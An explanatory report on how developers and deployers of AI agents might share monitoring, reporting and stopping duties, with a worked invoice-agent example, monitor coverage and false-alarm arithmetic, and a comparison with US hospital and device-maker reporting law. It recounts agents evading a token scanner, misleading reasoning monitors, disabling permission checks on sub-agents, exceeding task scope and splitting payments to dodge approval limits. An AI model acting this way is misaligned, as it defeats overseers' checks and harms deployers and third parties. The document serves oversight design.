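# Dividing monitoring duties between the developers and the deployers of AI agents

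## Who are the developer and the deployer, and what is there to monitor?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out with software tools on someone's behalf. Where a chatbot can recommend a flight, an agent can also buy the ticket. Businesses use agents to write and run code, browse websites, handle email and complete purchases, sometimes through hundreds of actions in one session. Often one organisation trained the AI model inside the agent and another runs the agent. When the agent does something nobody wanted, each organisation has part of the evidence and part of the power to respond.

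Monitoring duties are the obligations to keep watch on a working agent, to report what goes wrong and to intervene. How the two organisations should share them is unsettled. Clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users is still on the list of future work in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the term in recent US government documents on advanced AI.)

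Suppose a hypothetical building-supplies wholesaler uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives in a shared mailbox, compares it with the purchase order in the accounting system and, if the two match, pays it from the company's bank account. Someone in the finance department must first approve any payment above $10,000. The wholesaler pays an AI company for access to the model behind the agent instead of training its own.

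### Roles and arrangements

The AI company in this example is the developer. It trains a model and releases it through an interface or as files to download. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work on its own tasks, data and systems. Sometimes another company, the host, runs the developer's model for deployers. The host is often a cloud provider. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It passes the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and keeps it working until the task ends.

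*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles differently. It counts people who build the harness, which it calls scaffolding, as developers, and it uses "deployer" for whoever operates the system and serves it to users. Its example is Microsoft, which built OpenAI's models into its own products. If the wholesaler had bought its invoice agent ready-made from an accounting-software firm, that firm would be the deployer by these definitions and the wholesaler would be a user. The narrower usage has an advantage for questions about monitoring, because it applies "deployer" to the party that knows what the agent was supposed to do.

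One firm can fill several roles, and four arrangements cover most cases:

1. The developer runs its own agent, either on its own work or as a finished product that customers connect to their accounts.
2. A deployer calls the developer's model over an interface and runs the rest of the agent itself, as the wholesaler does.
3. A host stands between the two, and the deployer's calls go to the host's machines.
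4. A deployer downloads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs the whole agent on machines it controls.

What each party can observe varies a good deal between them, and in the last the developer may see nothing at all.

### The four layers of an agent

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked the public how to secure agents. In a reply filed on 9 March, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, divided an agent into four layers that together determine what it can do: the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the execution environment, meaning the machine, files and network connections it works in.

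| Layer | In the invoice agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the invoice and decides whether to pay | The developer; a deployer with downloaded weights can also alter its copy |
| Tools | Mailbox, purchase-order lookup, payment | The deployer selects and limits them, though outside firms often run them |
| Harness | Feeds invoices to the model, forwards its payment orders, keeps the log | The deployer, or the developer in a finished product |
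| Execution environment | Server, passwords, network access | The deployer, or the developer where it runs the agent |

Most security testing looks at the model, but Anthropic argues that this is the wrong way to judge how much damage a mistake could do. The same mistake by the same model has very different consequences depending on the system around it. An agent that makes payments, for instance, does not need to be able to pay just anyone. If the wholesaler restricts the payment tool to the bank accounts of approved suppliers, a misread account number produces a failed payment instead of sending money to a stranger.

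*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, has a similar breakdown. Models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, while tools and execution environments can be given fixed, conventional limits. The Forum concludes that security guidance for each party should match the layers that party directly controls. It also adds parties that a split between developer and deployer leaves out, including suppliers of tools and harnesses, and the merchants and websites that agents deal with.

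This is sound engineering, but it is also a convenient view for developers, since in the wholesaler's arrangement three of the four layers sit mostly with the customer. The number of layers each party holds does not settle who should monitor the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model can share its failure modes, so an unwanted behavior acquired in training may appear at many deployers at once. The wholesaler can restrict that behavior but cannot remove it through training.

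### Misbehaviour, attack and misuse

Misbehaviour here means that an agent acts against what its deployer or user intended, without an attacker or malicious user causing it. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong party. If the agent followed instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice, that is an attack, known as prompt injection. If a dishonest clerk told the agent to pay a supplier that does not exist, that is misuse. If the agent confused two suppliers with similar names, that is misbehaviour.

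NIST made much the same distinction in its request. It listed attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective. It left out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor sorted AI incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but noted that misuse can also be a security incident, as when a hosted model serves a request it is supposed to refuse.

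AI systems have long caused harm without an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. Those cases came from public media reports and nearly all predate today's agents, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave now. It does show that an account of AI failure focused on attackers would have left out most of the earlier recorded incidents.

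Anthropic gives three examples of agents that do harm while staying inside the permissions they hold:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only the messages that met both conditions. The agent deletes everything that meets either.
- An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message anyway, by editing the description of a calendar invite for a one-on-one meeting.
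- An agent that may not enter the human-resources system works out what employees earn by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

Nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. In the email case, the user's words can even be read the way the agent read them. Agents are also useful because they find ways to do a task that the user did not spell out. Anthropic concedes that whether such a method is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent does not have.

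These three are illustrations, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and the State Department was an affected third party, meaning an organisation affected by an agent that it had neither built nor deployed.

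The cause of a failure is often unclear at first. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may record a mistaken inference and rely on it from then on, and an attacker can plant a false note in the same way. Anthropic observes that both produce the same failure. A finance clerk who sees that the invoice agent has been using the wrong bank details for a supplier cannot tell from the payments alone whether the agent misread a letter or accepted a forged one. Someone has to start investigating before the type of problem is known.

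### The gap in the incident definition

Most large organisations already have people who respond to computer security incidents, and in principle they could also deal with misbehaving agents. The first difficulty is the definition of "incident". The U.S. Code, in wording from a 2014 law on federal information security, defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard guide to incident response, known as SP 800-61, adopts this definition.

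Anthropic argues that agents like the three above arguably have lawful authority. In the calendar case, the agent used a calendar that the user had given it access to. The salary case also doesn't breach confidentiality, which in the statute means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, because the agent read only documents it was allowed to read. The deleted emails come closer to a breach of integrity, which includes protection against improper destruction of information, but the user had given the agent the power to delete.

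The statute also has an alternative test that Anthropic does not discuss in its filing. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, and this test does not mention authority. If the wholesaler has a written security policy against splitting a payment to avoid the approval limit, an agent that splits one has arguably caused an incident. The gap is therefore narrower than Anthropic suggests, but it remains, because the policy test helps only where somebody anticipated the forbidden method, and agents are good at finding others.

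The guide's practical advice has a similar emphasis to the authority test. All seven of Nelson and colleagues' examples involve an attacker. According to Anthropic, the advice on detection is mainly about unauthorised access, stolen credentials and abnormal network traffic. An invoice agent that used a valid password and the usual connection to pay the wrong supplier would show none of these signs.

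SP 800-61 is voluntary for private companies, but Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect NIST's standards for agents to affect them anyway, through federal procurement, insurance and negligence suits, where the standards would be used to judge reasonable care. They summarise more than 80 replies to NIST's request and report that Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

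In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supplied part of what was missing when their joint document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), introduced the term "SI control incident". This is an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls on the scope of its task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The policies may be implicit, so the definition covers the calendar message and the salary inference if they count as significant. The emails fit less easily, because the user did tell the agent to delete messages and only the number is in dispute.

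The new definition has limited reach. The ten practices that go with it are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, adding only that they "may also apply" to deployers. SP 800-61 has not changed, though NIST lists an update as future work. At the May workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, placed AI within the guide's working definition when it is the victim or target. In slides from the same day, *AI Incident Management*, NIST planned to update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. A deployer's security team could therefore have two sets of guidance, and would have to guess the cause of a failure before it knew which one to use.

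### Five monitoring tasks

Runtime monitoring means watching an agent's actions while it works, or soon afterwards, to detect misbehaviour and respond. In a March report based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. Part of the difficulty is that "monitoring" covers several jobs, which can be divided into recording, detecting, judging, reporting and stopping. The party best placed to do one of these may be badly placed to do another.

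Suppose a $14,000 invoice falls due on a Friday evening, when nobody is at work to approve it, and the agent pays it in two instalments of $7,000. Monitoring starts with a log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what it sent to the bank. Without that log, the instalments would look like two ordinary payments. Anthropic calls the harness the natural place to keep such records, because every action passes through it.

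Detecting means flagging the two payments, among the thousands in the log, as worth checking. A fixed rule (same supplier, same day, total above the limit), a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, or an accountant at the end of the month could do this. The method largely determines whether detection happens before or after the money has gone.

Judging means deciding whether the behaviour found was misbehaviour. The wholesaler may have agreed with this supplier to pay in instalments, in which case the agent did well. Anthropic acknowledges that no definition can settle such questions in advance, since the answer often depends on the deployment, what the user wanted and what happened afterwards. The judge therefore needs to know the business, and control over a layer of the agent is not much help.

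Reporting gets a finding to the people who can use it, and the bank, the supplier, the developer and, in a serious case, a public authority may all need to hear of it. A single notice is unlikely to serve them all, because the bank wants account numbers while the developer wants to know what the model did and why. NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordination with affected parties, notice to government and publication as three separate practices. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal notice to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

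Stopping can mean anything from holding one payment to shutting the agent down. The wholesaler can cancel the agent's access to the bank within minutes, and it should find out what went wrong before restoring access. But if the model itself tends to work around approval limits, agents at other companies will keep splitting payments until the developer changes the model or their own deployers step in.

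## What can each side see while an agent is running?

Ordinarily, the wholesaler calls the developer's model through an interface, under terms that allow the developer to inspect the traffic. At each step, the harness sends the instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier steps to the developer's servers, which return the model's reply. The developer can see this traffic and what happens inside the model, while the deployer can see what it sends and receives and what happens in its own business.

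| Evidence | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, because the model runs on its servers | Yes, because its harness sends and receives them |
| The model's reasoning | Yes, in full | Often only a summary |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works | Yes, if it records or recreates them | No |
| Tool calls and results | The model's orders, and any results the harness sends back | Yes, including steps that never reach the model |
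| Effects in the deployer's systems | Only if they turn up in a later prompt | Yes, though sometimes late |
| What the user really wanted | Only as far as the prompt expresses it | Yes, by asking the user |
| Similar events at other deployers | Yes | Only if someone passes them on |

A "yes" here means that the party could get the evidence, whether or not anyone looks at it. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that firms running agents for others tend to have access to every input and output but may choose not to use it, for instance because of privacy concerns.

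### Inside the model

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be the best clue to why an agent did something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while the program ran. Each step could look like ordinary programming, but the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that the purpose was to get around the scanner.

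A deployer may never read that reasoning. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default replaced its models' reasoning with a summary, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's 186-page report on the security blog rud.is. With Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases most of what the model writes between tool calls. Anthropic does this to stop others from training rival models on Claude's output, which is a reasonable commercial and security aim, but it leaves customers with less evidence about their own agents.

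The full reasoning isn't always reliable either. During a cybersecurity exercise that the company believed was cut off from the internet, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning misled them too.

Anthropic had other ways to investigate. It restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript with the evidence altered, and it examined activations. The activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. A deployer can replay its own prompts, but over an interface it has no access to activations. Developers can also use them during live traffic: Anthropic told NIST that some of its classifiers for prompt injection read activations. (A classifier is a program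 that sorts inputs into categories, here safe and suspicious.)

### Inside the deployer's business

When the invoice agent splits the $14,000 payment, the developer's servers process two $7,000 payment orders and, if the harness returns the results, two confirmations. The servers receive nothing about the bank's later reversal of one payment or the supplier's phone call asking why the money arrived in two parts.

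Sometimes people learn of an agent's failure only from its effects. In a case from the August report, recounted on rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered any of these agents, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It could not reconstruct what had happened even though it was both the developer and the deployer.

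The user's intention is harder for a developer to recover than any log. An agent often lacks context, and the developer lacks it too, because both work from the same text. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags one of those decisions, a reviewer has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts.

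OpenAI's response to the token-splitting incident supports the same conclusion. The company built a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work, pauses the session when something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI left that final judgement to the person who had set the task, even though the users were inside OpenAI and working with its own model.

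### What developers look for in customer traffic

Most of what Anthropic has published about monitoring its customers concerns misuse. Its Safeguards Team builds detection to enforce the company's Usage Policy, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its transparency pages, and it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven kinds of harm, all involving a person or group using Claude for something forbidden: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is copying a model by training on its output.

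The clearest statement on misbehaviour is in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. For deployments to outside users, Anthropic wrote, "we do not have sabotage-oriented monitoring measures in place" beyond reports that users or outside researchers choose to send in. Sabotage is only one kind of misbehaviour, but Anthropic also wrote that its automatic monitors do not cover external deployments.

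thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the August report's list of what monitors inside the company look for, which begins with severe violations of user intent and deception of the user. A deployer would want to know much the same things about its own agents. The monitors covered all the reasoning from the most common agent harnesses, a quarter of the potentially damaging tool calls from common coding harnesses, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week by hand. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents by staff. The extension did not cover customers' use.

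Some safeguards on customer traffic catch misbehaviour by agents when it looks like misuse. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity as it happens. The company found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' systems. Claude Code, its coding product, has an automatic mode with classifiers for dangerous actions, and these would have stopped two of the three. Such a filter can catch an agent that uploads malicious software, because criminals do the same, but it is less likely to catch one that pays the wrong supplier, because that looks like an ordinary payment.

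A practical reason for the emphasis on misuse is that a developer can check for it by applying its own usage policy to any customer. To decide whether an agent had done what its user wanted, the developer would need a different standard for every deployer. Chan and colleagues expected real-time monitoring to work best where a flagged behaviour clearly violates an established policy.

Customers may also object to closer reading of their data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said that keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days would be unpopular and could lose it business, but it considered the step necessary for security.

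The argument for keeping the data is that some patterns appear only across multiple requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that same customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. So a developer can sometimes detect harm to a deployer before the deployer does.

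Developers can also use this broad view to study agents in general. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study in which Anthropic used a privacy-protecting tool to analyze millions of interactions in Claude Code and over the public interface. Anthropic examined how much independence people give agents and whether the agents' actions are risky. It concluded that effective oversight will need new infrastructure for monitoring agents after release.

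Even when a developer can see a problem, the deployer may not hear about it. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and loss of access among its responses to users who break its rules, and its threat report describes sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners. Neither channel is meant for a wholesaler whose agent made an honest mistake. As of February, Anthropic also had no automatic monitor on customer traffic that would have flagged such a mistake.

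A newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, could change this. Anthropic's *Covered models* says the safeguards are due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026 and combine automated safety monitoring with the option of keeping the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". This would help with misbehaviour only if the detection covered it and the customer received the alerts.

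### One fault at 500 deployers

This calculation uses invented round numbers to illustrate how much it matters that a deployer cannot see other deployers' runs. Suppose a fault in a model makes an agent split payments to avoid an approval limit in 1 run in 100,000, and 500 deployers each make 24,000 runs a year.

Together they make 500 × 24,000 = 12 million runs, which produce 12,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 120 faults. The average deployer has 120 ÷ 500 = 0.24 faults a year. If the faults strike independently and at the same rate everywhere, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the spread:

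- No fault: e^(−0.24) ≈ 0.787 of deployers, or about 393.
- Exactly one: 0.24 × 0.787 ≈ 0.189, or about 94.
- Two or more: the remaining 0.025, or about 12.

About 107 deployers therefore have at least one fault during the year, and only about 12 of them have a second. The other 94 or so see one odd payment and can reasonably explain it as an isolated accident. These counts also depend on deployers noticing every fault. If they notice half, about 57 will see one and about 3 will see a second.

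All 120 faults pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could notice a pattern if it examined enough of the traffic. If it sampled 10% of runs, it would expect to examine 12 of the faulty ones. At 0.2%, the lowest of the internal rates given above, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of examining any of them.

### Which flags are real?

Suppose instead that the developer monitors every run, and that the monitor catches all 120 faults but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. With nearly 12 million harmless runs, it would raise about 12,000 false alarms, and only about 1 in 100 flags would mark a real fault (120 ÷ (120 + 12,000)). A team reading 50 runs a week, as Anthropic's researchers do, would need more than four and a half years to get through one year's flags.

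Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale when it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its own evaluations, training and internal agents after its models broke into outside systems. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. The first pass was deliberately crude, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of a purpose-built monitor, but searches for rare events typically flag far more cases than there are real incidents. One of the four incidents happened in January and went unnoticed in the company's records until August.

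A second filter can remove most of the false alarms, but it may discard real faults too. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, though in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. A filter like that would reduce the 12,000 false alarms in the example to about 65. If it also lost half the real faults, 60 would remain, leaving a workable caseload of about 125 flags, nearly half of them real. However, Anthropic built this filter for its own employees' agents, in a workplace it knows well. Payments at 500 unrelated businesses would probably be harder to sort.

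A developer might also group similar flags to find shared faults, but innocent behaviour can produce similar flags too. If dozens of wholesalers have agreed with suppliers to pay in instalments, their agents will produce dozens of near-identical flags, and the text of the runs may contain nothing to distinguish these from real faults. Each wholesaler can check by looking at the contract or asking the person who approved it.

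Mistakes also get past human reviewers. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans and overturned 42,000, a little over one in ten. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all bans. But it does show that the company often changed its decision after learning something from the customer.

A single deployer can easily handle the volume. The same monitor would give the wholesaler about two false alarms a month, and a clerk could check each one against the purchase order. But a real fault would turn up only about once in four years, after roughly 100 false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, routinely miss critical ones. The clerk would have far fewer to check, but after two years of false alarms most people would stop reading them carefully.

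### If the faults cluster

These results depend heavily on the assumption that faults spread evenly. A fault may need a particular trigger that only some deployers have, such as a certain accounting tool or a badly worded instruction. The next table keeps the total at 120 and changes only the number of deployers where the fault can occur.

| Deployers where the fault can occur | Rate among their runs | Deployers with at least one | Deployers with two or more | Real share of flags at such a deployer |
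|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 107 | 12 | about 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 70 | 34 | about 1 in 21 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 3 |

If ten deployers are susceptible, each has about one fault a month. They will recognise a pattern without help, and a third of their flags will be real, so the developer's wider view adds little to detection. That view still matters for finding the cause, because each of the ten is likely to blame its own setup. Only the developer can see that nine others have the same fault, or compare the ten with the 490 unaffected deployers and find the accounting tool that the ten share.

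A deployer that sees its first split payment cannot tell which row of the table it is in. The developer could tell it, but would first need a few confirmed cases from deployers. In the evenly spread case, if deployers confirmed and passed on one fault in ten, the developer would have 12 known examples to help it search the rest of its traffic, and a reason to warn the 393 deployers that had seen nothing.

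## How does US law divide reporting between hospitals and device manufacturers?

A hospital that uses an infusion pump, which feeds drugs or fluids into a patient at a set rate, is in a similar position to the wholesaler with its agent. Its staff see what happened to the patient, but they can't see whether the same model has failed at other hospitals, and they can't redesign the pump. Since November 1991, US law has required hospitals to report what they know, and it gives the pump's manufacturer separate duties.

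The comparison is inexact because a developer receives the traffic when a deployer uses its model through an API, even if no one reports a problem. A device manufacturer depends much more on its customers to learn about problems, so it is more like a developer whose model deployers download and run themselves.

The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), usually called Part 803. They apply to "device user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics but not doctors' offices. Reports go to the manufacturer, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or to both. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the duties of each side, which combine like this:

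| Event | User facility | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Serious injury | Tells the manufacturer within 10 work days, or the FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Malfunction without serious harm | No duty | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
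| Event that needs urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has asked about in writing | No separate duty | Tells the FDA within 5 work days |
| The year's deaths and serious injuries | Sends the FDA a summary by 1 January | No matching duty |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is any failure of a device to meet its specifications or work as intended.

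The rule in the malfunction row leaves a large gap in reporting. If a nurse notices a pump running at ten times the set rate and stops it in time, the hospital does not have to report the malfunction. The FDA notes this on its website and invites voluntary reports. The manufacturer would have to report the malfunction, but only if someone told it. Under a similar rule for agents, the wholesaler would not have to report a wrong payment that the bank reversed.

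### Why Congress added hospitals

According to the history in FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014), the original regulation took effect on 13 December 1984 and covered manufacturers and importers. Hospitals did not yet have to report device problems to anyone.

The main evidence that this was a mistake came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office. For *Medical Devices* (1986), GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems during 1984 with ten types of device, including infusion pumps. When a hospital had reported a problem to an outside organisation, GAO traced the report by contacting each organisation in turn until the report either reached the FDA or went no further.

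*Medical Devices*, Chelimsky's (1987) GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that hospitals had told someone outside the hospital about 593 of an estimated 1,175 device problems, or about half. Manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%.

Chelimsky also described where some of the information was lost. Hospitals made 83% of their outside reports orally. More than half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to regional offices, which may not have forwarded them, and others went to independent distributors. More than half of the hospital staff surveyed didn't know they could report to the FDA.

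Hospitals were also less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital when it had injured a patient, and the one death in the survey went unreported. But they were almost twice as likely to report a problem when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device. This suggests that many hospitals contacted the manufacturer to get a device repaired, and that warning others was at most a side effect.

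GAO picked devices that experts considered troublesome, so its survey can't show the failure rate for devices in general. The problems also date from 1984, when the manufacturers' rule had been in force for a few weeks at most. GAO still expected the rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers could not report problems they had never heard about. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, was more hopeful and wanted to see how the rule worked before changing anything.

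Three years later, the head of GAO told the same subcommittee that reports to the FDA had risen from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000 (Bowsher, 1989, *Medical Devices*). But in any given year only a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so, and the agency could not distinguish a manufacturer with nothing to report from one that ignored the rule. Bowsher also recalled that hospitals in the earlier survey had acted to prevent a repeat in about 85% of cases. So the hospitals were mostly not careless, but dealing with their own machines did nothing for patients at other hospitals.

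GAO had proposed that a representative sample of hospitals report to manufacturers voluntarily, but Congress required all hospitals to report. Its *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* (1990) became law on 28 November 1990 and bound user facilities a year later. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) explains that Congress acted because hospitals had not been required to report "and, consequently, rarely did so".

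According to *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths* (Cooper, 1991), by an anaesthesia technology director at Massachusetts General Hospital, the law apparently met little opposition at the hearings. At a later FDA conference of about 200 people, participants feared a heavy reporting burden and more lawsuits. Some also doubted that the reports would be useful, since the FDA was already struggling with those from manufacturers and had no extra money to read more.

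The idea of sampling hospitals later returned in the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices*, which now contains an instruction to limit hospital reporting to a representative group of facilities. A plan was due within two years of November 1997. Until such a programme is fully running, the general reporting duty continues, and Part 803 still applies it to every user facility.

### When the duty begins

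The threshold for reporting is low. A hospital must report a death or serious injury if what it knows "reasonably suggests" that a device "may have caused or contributed" to it. The 1990 Act had required "a probability" that the device was involved, and Cooper noted that nobody yet knew exactly what that meant. Congress lowered the threshold in 1992 and applied much the same standard to hospitals and manufacturers.

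Part 803 also defines the words "or contributed" to include events that result from poor design, labelling or user error as well as from malfunction. If a patient receives too much of a drug and the staff can't tell whether the pump ran fast or a nurse typed the wrong rate, the hospital has to report the event either way. It doesn't need to believe that the pump malfunctioned. This spares hospitals from guessing at the cause, which deployers of AI agents might have to do under NIST's plan for separate guidance on attacks and malfunctions.

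A hospital or manufacturer does not have to report if a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. The hospital or manufacturer must keep the information that supports this conclusion.

The deadlines run from the day a party "becomes aware". Under Part 803, a hospital is aware as soon as its medical personnel have information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so a nurse's knowledge is enough even if she tells nobody. Hospitals have found the term confusing. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* lists the dates people had considered: the day of the event, the day a doctor or nurse knew, the day the risk manager heard, or the day staff decided that the device was involved.

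For a manufacturer's 30-day report, the knowledge of any employee counts, so a company that employs its own sales staff can't argue that the news never got past the regional office. Many of the messages in GAO's survey seem to have stopped there. The 5-day report has a narrower test. When the manufacturer itself finds that urgent action is necessary, the reporting period starts once that becomes clear to someone who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job involves collecting and reporting adverse events.

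Part 803's reporting deadlines don't limit how long it takes someone to suspect the device. If doctors first blame a patient's collapse on his illness and suspect the pump only a month later, the hospital's ten work days start then. With AI agents, whose mistakes can look like ordinary transactions, it could easily take longer to suspect a problem than to report it.

### Who has to find the cause

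Hospitals and manufacturers differ most in what they must do after the first suspicion. A hospital must report what it "reasonably" knows, meaning what is in its documents and what it can learn by reasonable follow-up within its facility, but it has no duty to investigate further. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (online edition of the federal regulations, as of June 2026) requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate the cause. The manufacturer must obtain whatever is missing from the hospital's report, and its own "reasonable" knowledge includes anything it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If it still can't complete the report, it must explain why and describe what it tried.

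This split seems sensible because the manufacturer has the engineers, the design records and the complaints from other hospitals. But it may not have the pump. eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* requires the hospital to report the model, the serial number, a description of the event, whether the device was available for evaluation and whether it was returned to the manufacturer, but does not require the hospital to return the device.

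The FDA has repeatedly limited what it requires of hospitals. Its *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995), the final regulation under the 1990 Act, dropped a proposal for compulsory staff training, a change the agency estimated would save $29.1 million a year. When the FDA required manufacturers to report electronically in 2014, it let hospitals continue to report on paper, citing the cost to them and the relatively low volume of their reports.

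In the 1995 regulation, the FDA also dropped its plan to make manufacturers submit monthly statistical analyses of trends. It decided that the benefit did not justify the cost, since it would be entering the reports into its own database anyway and could run the analysis cheaply itself. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous trend must still send a 5-day report. The FDA handles the routine search for patterns across the industry, as it is the only party that receives reports from every manufacturer.

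Hospitals and manufacturers must both have written procedures for spotting possible events, deciding by a standard process whether each is reportable, and sending reports on time. They must also keep an event file that records how they reached each decision, including a decision not to report. FDA staff may inspect and copy these files. A hospital must keep them for two years, and a manufacturer for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. If a hospital considers the pump and wrongly rules it out, an inspector can at least find out who decided that and why.

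The annual summary gives the FDA another check. For each event, it lists the device, its manufacturer, what happened and where the hospital sent its report. An official could compare this with the manufacturer's reports and notice if an injury was missing. However, a hospital that made no reports during the year doesn't have to file a summary, so the FDA can't tell whether it had nothing to report or failed to report. The FDA had the same problem with manufacturers in the 1980s.

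The statute also addresses hospitals' fear that reporting will expose them to lawsuits. Nobody may use a hospital's report as evidence in a civil case between private parties unless the person who made it knew it contained false information. The FDA may not reveal which hospital reported, except in certain circumstances, such as enforcement cases and communications with the manufacturer. An injured patient can still sue using other evidence. Manufacturers' reports do not get the same protection. Part 803 provides only that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

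### One injury, day by day

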